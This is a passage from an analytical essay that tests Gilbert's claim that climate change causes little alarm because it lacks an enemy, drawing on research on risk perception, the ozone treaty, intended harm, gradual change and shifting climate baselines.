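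In an experiment she ran with Shafir and Blais, people were more willing to risk a rare bad outcome when they had learned the odds from experience than when they were shown them. Participants chose between two decks of cards. Every card in the safe deck won $9. In the risky deck, nine cards in ten won $10 and the tenth won nothing, so both decks were worth $9 a card on average. Of the participants who learned what the decks contained by drawing as many sample cards as they liked, 24 percent chose the safe deck, compared with 72 percent of those who saw the odds on pie charts.

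People who sample the cards keep updating their impression and give the latest draws the most weight. A rare bad card probably hasn't turned up lately, so they mostly discount it, but they give it too much weight when it has just turned up. Weber thought that the same process kept people calm about the climate. In many regions serious and noticeable damage from warming was still rare, and even farmers and fishermen might not experience enough of it to become alarmed. Climate scientists differed because some of them had seen the effects in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and their training made them readier to trust a statistical model.

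Weber's own example of vaccination shows that lack of experience can't be the whole reason why warnings about the climate leave people calm. Parents read in a brochure that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and a growing number refuse it. The statistic frightens them even though they haven't seen such a seizure, while their doctors, who have given thousands of uneventful injections, recommend the vaccine. Weber's account also needs the point about distance, because people find a seizure next week more concrete than a flood in fifty years.

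Weber's theory has more trouble explaining the alarm about terrorism. Most Americans had no personal experience of terrorism either, and had only seen it on television. The theory can explain their alarm only if watching an attack counts as experience, but then it is hard to tell apart from Sunstein's explanation, which relies on easily recalled memories.

If Weber is right, people should become alarmed once the damage arrives, even without an enemy, and their alarm should rise after a bad season and fall after a few mild ones. The necessity reading, on which alarm requires an enemy, conflicts with the first prediction. Gilbert's feature of immediacy can explain it, and he said much the same about farmers in 2019. But his four features give no reason to expect that people living with the same slow threat will worry more or less depending on last year's weather.

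People may have had more experience of warming than Weber assumed, or at least believed they had. Researchers had long supposed that people could not experience climate change, but Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, describes a study by the environmental scientist Karen Akerlof, who found that people already believed they were experiencing global warming. They noticed it in the seasons and the water levels of lakes as well as in single weather events. Such reports don't show whether experience caused the belief, however. A mild winter might persuade someone that the climate is changing, but people who already believe this are also more likely to interpret a mild winter as a sign of it.

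Weber became less hopeful that fear could prompt action on climate change. In 2006 she had suggested provoking a gut reaction by simulating the future of places people cared about, though she warned that people who worried more about warming might worry less about other risks. In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010), she judged that decisions based on emotion were unlikely to produce much action and that attempts to scare people could backfire. Decisions based on calculation were no more promising, because people give uncertain future damage much less weight than the certain cost of preventing it now. Weber thought that rules of moral or social responsibility offered the best prospects. If she was right, a rule about emissions could change what people do without first making them afraid.

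### Why Americans disagreed with each other

Gilbert, Sunstein and Weber all tried to explain why Americans in general were calm about climate change. But some Americans were very worried, although they faced the same faceless and gradual threat. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues explain this disagreement with the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to accept or reject a risk according to the values of their group. People who favour hierarchy and individual enterprise are inclined to doubt environmental risks, because accepting them would justify restrictions on commerce and industry. People with egalitarian and communal values are suspicious of commerce and industry and more willing to believe that they do harm.

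Sunstein objected that this theory cannot explain the sudden jump in concern after September 2001, because values change slowly. The theory addresses why groups differ, so it is poorly suited to explaining why concern rose in all of them at once.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested another rival explanation in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*. Many scientists assumed that the public was too calm about climate change because it understood too little science and relied on fast, emotional thinking. If so, people who know more science and are better with numbers should be more concerned. The researchers asked about 1,500 American adults to rate the risk of climate change, and tested their scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. Those who scored higher were very slightly less concerned on average.

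The average combined two opposite trends. Higher scores went with somewhat more concern among people with egalitarian and communal values, but with less concern among those with hierarchical and individualistic values, so the two groups differed most among the highest scorers. Kahan and his colleagues suggested that people use their ability to fit the evidence to their group's position. This can make sense for the individual, whose opinion has no effect on the climate but may well affect their friendships.

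The study was a survey, so it cannot show that learning more science would push any particular person away from the other side. It also measured perceived risk, not anger or fear. But its results pose a problem for the premise that climate change fails to set off an alarm everyone has inherited. If the threat has no enemy for anyone, the lack of an enemy cannot explain why some Americans worry and others don't.

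Gilbert has a partial defence, because moral offence, one of the features he says make a threat alarming, may depend on the observer. Someone who already distrusts industry could see emissions as another wrong done for profit, while someone who admires industry sees an honest business. People's values would then affect whether they are alarmed. This amendment is plausible, but it means nobody can predict from the threat alone whether people will find it alarming.

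### The ozone layer

Governments had already acted against another danger to the atmosphere that had no enemy behind it. In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to control CFCs. Sunstein reported that 183 countries had ratified it, that emissions had fallen by more than 95 percent, and that the ozone layer was expected to recover by 2050.

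Ozone depletion and climate change are so alike that, as Sunstein noted, many Americans confuse them. Both are side effects of useful technology. Both involve gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and both pose greater risks to future generations than to the people releasing the gases. If climate change fails to alarm people because it has no enemy, as Gilbert argues, ozone depletion should have failed to alarm them too.

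Americans were alarmed about the ozone layer in the 1970s. When the danger received heavy news coverage, consumers greatly reduced their use of spray cans containing CFCs, and in 1978 the federal government banned most of those products. People had a definite harm to fear, skin cancer from ultraviolet light. They did not yet have the image of a hole in the sky, because scientists did not report the seasonal thinning over Antarctica until 1985. That image may have helped the treaty along, but it can't explain why shoppers had already changed their habits.

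Giving up spray cans was also easy, since roll-on deodorant works about as well. Ozone depletion and climate change differed far more in how hard they were to address than in any of the features Gilbert describes.

| | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an enemy? | No | No |
| How does the damage develop? | Gradually, with the worst in the future | Gradually, with the worst in the future |
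| Where do the gases come from? | Chemicals made by a few firms | Fuel burning and many other activities |
| Were there substitutes? | Yes, on sale or in development | None as compact and portable as fossil fuels |
| Would the United States have gained by acting alone? | Yes | Not on the leading estimates of the time |

The entries on substitutes follow Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on an environmental law blog. The post adds that the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals predicted economic ruin but never mounted a denial campaign as large as the later one over fossil fuels. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) thought that even Sunstein had underestimated the practical difference. He pointed out that a much broader set of activities causes climate change, and that dealing with it takes a far larger and deeper range of measures.

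The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the ozone treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein concluded that such calculations explain why the United States pushed for the ozone treaty and rejected the climate treaty. They cannot explain how the move against CFCs began, though, because shoppers had turned against spray cans about a decade before the agency produced its figures. Public worry also changed the costs and benefits. Once people stopped buying the cans, Sunstein observed, CFC products were less profitable, so the industry had less reason to resist regulation and more reason to develop substitutes.

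The treaty alone would be weak evidence against Gilbert, because governments can sign a treaty that benefits them without anyone feeling alarmed. The shoppers who changed deodorants are better evidence, because they worried about a threat with no enemy behind it and acted on that worry before any law required it. Their behavior is enough to refute the reading of Gilbert in which a threat must have an enemy to cause alarm, though it is little evidence of how strong their worry was.

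The case also counts against the weaker claim that a threat needs at least one of Gilbert's four features. In the mid-1970s the predicted cancers were years away, the ozone thinning was gradual, and using hairspray broke no ancient moral rule. Gilbert's later list, which includes threats that are "personal", fits better if the word covers a danger to one's own body. On that reading, however, a threat can be personal without involving another person, and an enemy is only one of several things that can frighten people.

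The lack of an intentional enemy may still contribute to weak public alarm, since nobody knows how much angrier Americans would have been if a foreign power had been destroying the ozone layer on purpose. But neither ozone depletion nor climate change involved such an enemy, so its absence cannot explain why governments dealt quickly with ozone depletion and not with climate change.

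## Experiments on whether intended harm seems worse, 2003 to 2026

Psychologists have tested whether a harm seems worse when somebody intended it. They describe the same harm to two groups of people, give each group a different cause, and compare the answers.

### The executive and the river

In a series of studies published as *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske reported that people judge the same damage to be larger when somebody intended it. They called this effect harm magnification.

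In one study, 80 people read about the chief executive of a company that shared its profits with its staff. He made a bad investment, and the employees lost part of their pay. Some participants read that he had made a mistake, and others read that he had invested badly on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. Everyone then rated the harm to the employees from 0 to 100. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but the ratings were 39 percent higher when the executive had acted deliberately, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

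A higher rating is not clearly a mistake. Employees whose boss has cheated them lose some pay and their reason to trust him, and they may expect him to do it again. Participants could fairly have counted this as part of the harm.

That defence is harder to make when people are estimating a sum of money. In another study, people read about a town with a crippling water shortage, then watched a list of the losses flash by on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and estimated the total, which was $2,862. Those who had read that the cause was too little rain estimated $2,753 on average, only 4 percent too low, while those who had read that a man deliberately diverted the river estimated $5,120, 79 percent too high.

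The exaggeration persisted when the researchers paid people for accuracy and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, when people had a separate space for punitive damages. The separate space is a useful check because those participants could punish the man as heavily as they liked without changing their estimate of the town's losses. Still, Scientific American reports that the river study had only 55 participants, so the true size of the effect could be quite different.

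The river study also compares a man with the weather, so it does not separate the effect of intent from the effect of human agency. People might have exaggerated the losses nearly as much if the man had diverted the river by accident. Scientific American describes the comparison as one between accidental and deliberate diversion, which would remove part of the problem. But the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, describes a drought. So does *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post on the research, which adds that the study could not test whether blame explained the result because no person was responsible for the lack of rain.

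The executive study is better evidence about intent, because a person causes the loss in both versions, but it doesn't fully separate intending harm from knowing about it. Only the executive who acted on purpose knew what would happen to his employees' pay. Some of the 39 percent may be a reaction to that knowledge, which a company that pumps a town's wells dry for profit would also have. This executive is also a mild enemy, since he wanted his employees to lose money only so that they would work harder.

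These results support the contribution reading of Gilbert's argument, insofar as estimates of harm are part of alarm. They do not support the necessity reading, in which people stay calm without an enemy, because people estimated the damage from the drought almost correctly and misjudged damage only when there was a culprit.

### The wish to blame

Ames and Fiske thought that people exaggerate intended harm because they are building a case against whoever did it. In some of the studies where a person caused the harm in both the intentional and unintentional versions, they measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish that person. When they controlled for this desire, intent had no further effect on the estimates of harm, a result psychologists call full mediation.

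This kind of mediation analysis shows that the data are consistent with the explanation, but not whether the wish to punish came before the judgment of harm. Someone who thinks the employees suffered terribly, for whatever reason, will also want the executive punished. A participant who ticks a box for severe punishment may only think the executive deserves it, without feeling any urge to punish him.

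Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, tried to measure people's urge to blame, condemn and punish. They borrowed methods from animal research, in which researchers infer what an animal wants from what it chooses and how long it keeps working for it. Participants who had read about an intended harm were more likely than others to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. In a further experiment, the researchers measured how much effort people put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept going.

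This is closer to alarm than an estimate of damages is, because people put in effort that they could have used for something more pleasant. It is better evidence about the anger in alarm than about the worry, since people can punish the man who diverted the river without being afraid of him.

Intent can also change how people see the victim. Scientific American describes experiments by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania in which people read about a nurse who cut off the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who read that the nurse did it intentionally credited the patient with more mental capacity than those who read that it was unintentional. Believing that a victim can feel more gives people another reason to think the harm was worse.

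Much like Gilbert, Ames and Fiske suggested that policymakers may spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, and that some of the money might do more good against global warming and malnutrition. Their experiments supply a mechanism that Gilbert's essay lacked, but no participant allocated a budget. The suggestion also depends on how much policymakers overestimate intended harm in practice. If officials overestimated the damage from terrorism by 79 percent, as participants did with the river, that could affect a choice between two programmes of nearly equal value, but it would not explain why a government spent many times more on the lesser danger.

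### Judges, lawyers and other people

One might expect judges to resist this effect, because they are legally supposed to assess a loss separately from the guilt of whoever caused it. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 criminal judges, who had worked in criminal law for 19 years on average, with 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. Participants read short stories in which one character hurt another, either deliberately or by accident, with the same result for the victim. They rated, from 1 to 9, how wrong the action was, how much punishment it deserved and how harmful it was.

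Lay people, attorneys and judges all rated intended harm as more severe than accidental harm. Gruesome descriptions of the injuries led lay people, but not attorneys or judges, to judge an action as more wrong.

Baez and colleagues also found that judges and attorneys rated accidental harm as less severe than lay people did, while the groups hardly differed on intended harm. They took this as a sign that expertise weakens bias. But if the injuries are the same, the bias is the difference between the ratings of intended and accidental harm, and that difference was larger among the legal professionals. They may have learned not to overreact to accidents, or to care even more about intent, which much of criminal law depends on.

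The question is ambiguous because it asked participants to rate how harmful the character's *action* was. Someone could reasonably call a stabbing a more harmful kind of action than a stumble, even if both victims had the same injuries. The river study avoids this ambiguity by listing the losses, which total $2,862 regardless of what anyone thinks of the man.

Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, found harm magnification in much more ordinary behaviour. They mainly studied moral wrongness, but they also asked 226 Americans how harmful various acts were, such as pulling the emergency brake on a subway train. People rated deliberate acts a full point higher than accidental ones on a scale from 0 to 6. The standardised effect (*d*), which measures the difference relative to the spread of people's answers, was 0.56.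 By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* describes an experiment in which Black and white participants judged how much harm a person did by using another group's culture. The average harm rating was 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in a neutral version and 2.32 when the intentions were good. Without the neutral version, the experiment couldn't have shown whether bad intentions increased perceived harm or good ones reduced it. Bad intentions moved the ratings about twice as far from neutral as good ones did. Participants also saw some harm without any hostile intent, and Black participants saw more harm overall than white participants did.

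Several groups of researchers, using different stories, have found that people rate intended harm as worse, so the evidence for that is fairly strong. The evidence that people get the sums wrong depends much more on Ames and Fiske's own work, because neither Baez and colleagues nor Sweetman and McManus repeated the river study, which is the one with a correct answer.

Gilbert's evolutionary account implies that sensitivity to intent should appear well beyond samples from American colleges and websites. Kupfer and colleagues (2020) cite a study by Barrett and colleagues in eight small-scale and two Western societies. In all but one, people judged intended harms such as theft more harshly than unintended ones. This roughly fits an evolved tendency, although the exception suggests that culture can weaken it, and a rule that is useful everywhere could also spread without genetic evolution.

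### Side effects that people foresee

The comparison between deliberate and accidental harm fits climate change badly, because climate change is neither an attack nor quite an accident. In *Climate change and moral judgement* (2012), the psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff listed six reasons why people may not feel a moral duty to act on climate change. They called one of these the "blamelessness of unintentional action". People react more strongly to intentional wrongs, they argued, and nobody is warming the planet on purpose. They presented this as a hypothesis about climate change that still needed research.

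An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reported in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), had already made the hypothesis look doubtful. Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82 percent said yes.

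Other people read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. The chairman was just as indifferent, but only 23 percent said he had helped intentionally. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 and found an even larger difference between the two versions.

Like the company that emptied the town's wells, the chairman knows what will happen but doesn't want it for its own sake. If most people call this intentional harm, they can blame someone for harm he didn't aim to cause, and emissions from burning fuel might offend them more than Gilbert or Markowitz and Shariff supposed.

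Still, the chairman is much easier to blame than most people who burn fuel. He makes the decision alone, an adviser has told him exactly what it will do, and he announces that he doesn't care. Someone who drives to work adds imperceptibly to a problem with billions of contributors and may feel bad about it. Knobe's result applies better to the head of an oil company who has read the scientific reports.

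Researchers disagree about what people mean when they call the chairman's side effect intentional. On one view, people blame him first, and the blame distorts their judgement of his intentions. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, challenged this view with six studies. They found that judgements of intention depend on how much the agent seems to want the outcome. A chairman who is indifferent to environmental damage may seem at least willing to cause it, so calling the damage intentional would not be a simple error.

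The dispute matters for Gilbert's list because he treated an enemy and a broken moral rule as two features that a threat either has or lacks. If blame can shape what people see as intentional, they may see an enemy behind a threat because they already think the threat is wrong. Someone who considers pollution evil would then be more likely to see the polluter as hostile.

People can call something intentional without being angry about it. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* describes three studies of stories like Knobe's in which anger did not explain why people called harmful side effects intentional. Judgements of responsibility correlated with judgements of intention, but anger did not correlate with blame in two of the studies, and in the third, angrier people blamed the agent less. The 82 percent in Knobe's experiment are therefore weak evidence of alarm. They show that people will hold someone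 responsible for a foreseen side effect, which is a much calmer reaction than Gilbert had in mind.

According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a 2026 review, people can blame someone who did not foresee a harm if they believe that the person could or should have foreseen it. Intentional violations attract more blame across cultures, but carelessness attracts some too. The lack of a villain alone is therefore unlikely to make climate change seem like nobody's fault.

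A better test of what the intent to harm adds would keep the human agent and their foresight of the harm the same. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron came close in 2002, when they studied whether people prefer indirect harm. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated two of their scenarios with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online.

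In one scenario, a parasitic disease threatens a zoo that houses 200 species extinct elsewhere. The zookeeper can painlessly poison the five species in which the parasite breeds, or poison the parasite directly, knowing that this will also wipe out five species. Either way, five equally valuable species die and most of the others survive. The only difference is that killing the animals is the method in the first case and a foreseen side effect in the second.

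People tended to judge the side effect as less wrong. Across both scenarios, Ziano and colleagues found effects of 0.46 and 0.47, compared with 0.70 in the original research. For the zoo alone, the effect was 0.41 in Hong Kong and 0.36 among the Americans. I would put more weight on these zoo figures, because the other scenario does not separate an aim from a side effect. In it, an official either lowers a former alcoholic's priority score for a liver transplant or raises everyone else's, and in both cases he intends to keep the man from getting the transplant.

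So the aim seems to matter modestly when foresight is the same. Participants also saw both options side by side, which encourages them to look for a difference. The zookeeper is trying to save animals, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would think of someone who poisoned five species out of spite.

### Moral offence without a wish to harm

Gilbert illustrated moral offence mainly with rules about food and sex. If people find impure acts wrong whether or not they are intentional, a threat could offend them even without an enemy.

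Early experiments suggested that intent matters less when people judge impure acts than when they judge harmful ones. As Sweetman and McManus recount, Young and Saxe found in 2011 that people judged accidentally poisoning a co-worker's coffee to be much less wrong than doing it deliberately, but accidentally washing one's mouth out with urine to be only slightly less wrong than doing it on purpose. But the two acts also differ in other ways, since washing one's mouth out with urine is stranger and less serious than poisoning someone, and usually affects only the person who does it.

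Kupfer and colleagues used better-matched acts, all of which affected other people. For example, someone leaving a crowded lift either pressed the buttons for every floor or farted, by accident or on purpose. The importance of intent did not differ significantly between harmful and impure acts. The study had 237 participants but only 14 scenarios, and Sweetman and McManus calculated that it had at most a 25 percent chance of detecting a small difference.

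Sweetman and McManus therefore expanded the set to 70 scenarios and found that intent mattered somewhat less for impurity. The difference was 0.27, or 0.28 when they pooled their results with the earlier ones. They also reanalysed Kupfer and colleagues' data with a method that does not assume equal steps between the points on a rating scale, and the difference became statistically significant. Other analyses of those data were inconclusive, so the evidence comes mainly from the new experiment.

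The amount of wrongdoing seems to matter far less when people judge impure acts than when they judge harmful ones. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, asked people how wrong it was to throw a small or a large rock at a farm animal, or to eat a small or a large amount of flesh from a dead person. They matched the wording so that "small" and "large" appeared equally often for both kinds of act.

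| What differed between versions | Effect on wrongness of harmful acts (*d*) | Effect on wrongness of impure acts (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or accidental, Sweetman and McManus | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| Larger or smaller amount, Rottman and Young, first study | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Larger or smaller amount, Rottman and Young, second study | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Intent has a large effect on both kinds of act. This agrees with Gilbert's later remark that moral offence and intention are intertwined.

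But in these experiments, an act is intentional if the person means to perform it, even without meaning to hurt anyone. The passenger who farts on purpose need not want the others to suffer, and the people eating kittens in Gilbert's example would also be acting on purpose. Driving a car is just as deliberate, but no rule makes the act itself disgusting, so the absence of an enemy does little to explain why people find it inoffensive.

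Rottman and Young's result suggests that disgust would be a poor guide to policy even if people came to feel it about emissions. People who thought of carbon dioxide as filth might object to a trace of it almost as strongly as to a million tonnes. Their reaction would not be in proportion to the danger, and Gilbert made the same complaint about reactions to terrorism.

### From past damage to future threats

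In nearly all these experiments, people judge harm that has already happened in a story, but Gilbert wanted to know why people don't fear future harm. A person estimating the losses of a town without water knows that the shortage occurred and how it began, while someone thinking about a future shortage has to judge whether and how soon it will happen.

People can have good reason to be more alarmed by a threat when an enemy is behind it. A saboteur who fails to blow up the town's pumping station can find a weaker point and try again, unlike a drought. Experiments on past damage leave out this reason for alarm because they hold the harm fixed, so they could understate how much an enemy adds to fear of the future. They could also overstate it, because the urge to blame may be much weaker before anyone has done anything.

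The invented harms are also small. *Which Matters More*, a 2025 study of blame and praise, reports that intentions predicted blame less well when outcomes were severe, though only when participants judged from other people's perspective. If this holds more widely, a doubled estimate of a $2,862 loss is a poor guide to how people would react to a threat to whole cities.

Some research on hazards comes closer to Gilbert's question. In four experiments, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014, *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*) found that people judged the same outcome more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. For instance, the deaths of a given number of birds seemed worse when caused by an oil spill than by nature. Kahneman and Ritov had found the same pattern with pledges of money. In the oil spill example, too, the harm was unintended.

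Siegrist and Sütterlin also gave people identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, and people still evaluated nuclear power more negatively. The researchers attribute the difference to people's existing feelings about each technology, which affect how they interpret new facts. Both technologies are human inventions and neither has an enemy behind it, so a hazard can look worse because of its associations even when intent and human involvement don't differ.

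People do not always rate human-made hazards as more dangerous than natural ones. In *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, 68 people rated five natural hazards and 28 technological ones, and on average they saw a similar, moderate risk to ecosystems from both types. They considered the natural hazards far less avoidable. The survey compared different hazards, while the experiments varied the cause of the same damage, so the results don't contradict each other. The survey does suggest that other differences between real hazards can easily hide a modest effect of human causation.

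Climate change allows a more direct comparison, because people disagree about whether humans or natural processes are causing it. Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2020), in *The climate change beliefs fallacy*, write that these beliefs drive both how risky people think climate change is and what they do to limit it. But people can believe in a human cause without believing in an enemy, and the belief tends to come with other political and cultural commitments. It also gives people a practical reason to act, whereas someone who thinks the sun is warming the planet may be very worried and still see no point in driving less.

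## Evidence on gradual and distant change, 2009 to 2026

Two of Gilbert's four features, immediacy and sudden onset, don't require an enemy. If people stay calm about slow or distant dangers regardless of the cause, the lack of an enemy explains less of their calm.

The idea that people don't react to slow change can mean three different things. Suppose a 30-minute train journey gets a minute longer every year for twenty years, and three passengers don't complain.

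| What happened to the change | Does the passenger know the journey takes 50 minutes? | Does that seem too long? | What might prompt a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It went unnoticed | No | – | A stopwatch |
| It became normal | Yes | No | An old timetable |
| The passenger tolerates it | Yes | Yes | A faster alternative, or some hope that complaining would work |

In Gilbert's examples, people don't notice a refrigerator's hum, while they have either come to see Los Angeles traffic as normal or merely tolerate it. The difference matters for climate change because information can help people who haven't noticed the warming or have forgotten what the weather used to be like. It helps much less when people already know the climate has changed and think they can do nothing about it.

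### Gradual cheating

An experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) once looked like strong evidence that people overlook wrongdoing when it grows slowly. The researchers showed 76 people photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the pennies' value. Participants either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent.

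For half of the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, they rose by roughly 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for six rounds, and approved 52 percent of them after the gradual rise and 24 percent after the jump. The means and spreads that Gino and Bazerman reported give a standardised effect (*d*) of about 0.86, which is large.

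Participants might have approved a false estimate knowing it was false. They earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, with a one in ten chance of a random check and a $5 fine if the check showed the estimate was wrong. Approving a false estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so a participant who knew it was false had no financial reason to refuse.

In a second experiment, 74 people judged twelve estimates and then made four of their own, earning money only for those within 10 percent of the true amount. Their guesses averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. The gradual rise seemed to raise people's idea of what the jar contained, but to well below $14. Judging by these figures, many of the people who signed for $14 had noticed that something was wrong and tolerated it.

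But Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the studies, and it failed to confirm the main result. In February 2025 he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. His statement is in Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, part of a project in which Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. He also reported there that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he himself had never had access to the raw data. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists a 2025 replication by Fong and colleagues of the first study. For the original paper, FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* records one failed replication and no successful ones.

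The failed replication means that the 52 and 24 percent figures can't be used as evidence that people notice gradual wrongdoing less readily than sudden wrongdoing, though it doesn't show that they notice both equally readily. Work on bribery also gives little reason to assume that small steps are especially dangerous. In four studies led by Nils Köbis, people were more likely to pay a bribe when the opportunity came suddenly than when they reached it gradually, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. The participants were choosing their own behavior, though, so the studies provide little evidence about how people judge slow misconduct by others.

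### When a problem becomes rarer or more common

Gilbert later studied a related question in the laboratory. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw a constant mixture hardly changed their answers.

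The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the borderline ones. In the dot experiments, neither a warning that blue dots would become less common nor a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants prevented the shift.

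Gilbert's essay was about a growing danger, so this evidence that people keep finding threats when there are fewer of them doesn't contradict it. In another version of the experiment, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, and people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. If people judge summers in the same way, they will stop calling a moderately hot summer hot once such summers are common. This supports Gilbert's claim that people can get used to a worsening problem, although the effect also occurs with coloured dots, where there is no enemy.

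The experiments don't support Gilbert's claim that people get used to change because it is slow. Levari and colleagues reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some students and all at once for others. Compared with those of students who saw a constant mixture, judgments shifted by 15.9 on the study's statistical scale after a gradual decline and 15.3 after an abrupt one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to respond to how common something has become, not how quickly it became so. However, the comparison involved only 37 students in three groups, and the abrupt change was a decline. A sudden increase, which is closer to what Gilbert had in mind, might affect people differently.

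The shift also mostly affected dots in the middle of the color range. Students still called the bluest dots blue, so a similar change in standards could lead people to overlook a mild heatwave but not a nearby wildfire.

Later research has raised doubts about how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), cite work that found it when people judged women's body sizes but not men's. They also trained a simple neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. The network erred in the opposite direction from people, putting too many items in the common category, which suggests that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human result.

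People sometimes make the opposite error. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search, such as looking for an object in a cluttered picture, people miss more targets when targets are rare. They found that feedback was critical to which error people make. Hardly anyone gets feedback on whether a summer was unusually hot, so the experiments without feedback are probably the better guide to how people judge the weather.

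### How soon unusual weather becomes normal

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts that 12.8 million people in the continental United States sent between March 2014 and November 2016. They picked out posts about weather by searching for a list of words, and checked 6,000 posts by hand to see how well this worked.

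The researchers compared each county's temperature in each week of the year with its average for that week in 1981–1990. Some places had warmed a lot since then, while others had warmed little or cooled, often by different amounts in different seasons. The researchers could therefore test whether the same unusual temperature attracted less comment where people had already lived through several years of it. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

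People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season, but this soon wore off when it recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the old average attracted extra posts at first, but not after a county had had such weather for more than five years in a row. Extra comment on unusual heat in hot and humid places seemed to fade even faster, though the estimates were less precise. When Moore and colleagues included dry places, the initial effect of heat was smaller and the estimates of how it faded became very uncertain.

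They inferred that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the years from two to four counting most. As a formula, the temperature that people expect in year *y* is

*B*(*y*) = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)

where *T* is the temperature in each earlier year and the weights *w* add up to 1. People find the weather remarkable to the extent that *T*(*y*) differs from *B*(*y*).

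In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar effect, "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and so underestimates the long decline. Moore and colleagues found a baseline that moves within a few years, so the same person can forget what used to be normal.

A simplified example shows what the formula implies about slow and sudden change. It gives all seven years equal weight and ignores ordinary variation in the weather. One town warms by 3 °C overnight and stays that warm, while another warms by 0.05 °C a year for sixty years.

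| Years since the change began | Sudden town: total warming | Sudden town: warming compared with what people expect | Gradual town: total warming | Gradual town: warming compared with what people expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 °C | 3 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 5 | 3 °C | 1.3 °C | 0.25 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 8 | 3 °C | 0 °C | 0.4 °C | 0.25 °C |
| 60 | 3 °C | 0 °C | 3 °C | 0.25 °C |

After eight years, residents of the sudden town find the new climate entirely normal. Residents of the gradual town are never surprised by more than a quarter of a degree, however hot it gets. The yearly surprises add up to the same total in both towns, but residents of the sudden town experience them all within eight years, when they could start a political campaign, while those in the gradual town experience them in amounts too small to distinguish from ordinary weather.

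Variation in the weather makes such small differences even harder to see. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 simulations of the American climate in the 21st century under high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming became very large relative to 1981–2010 but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and in 26 percent of years the weather was cooler than people would expect.

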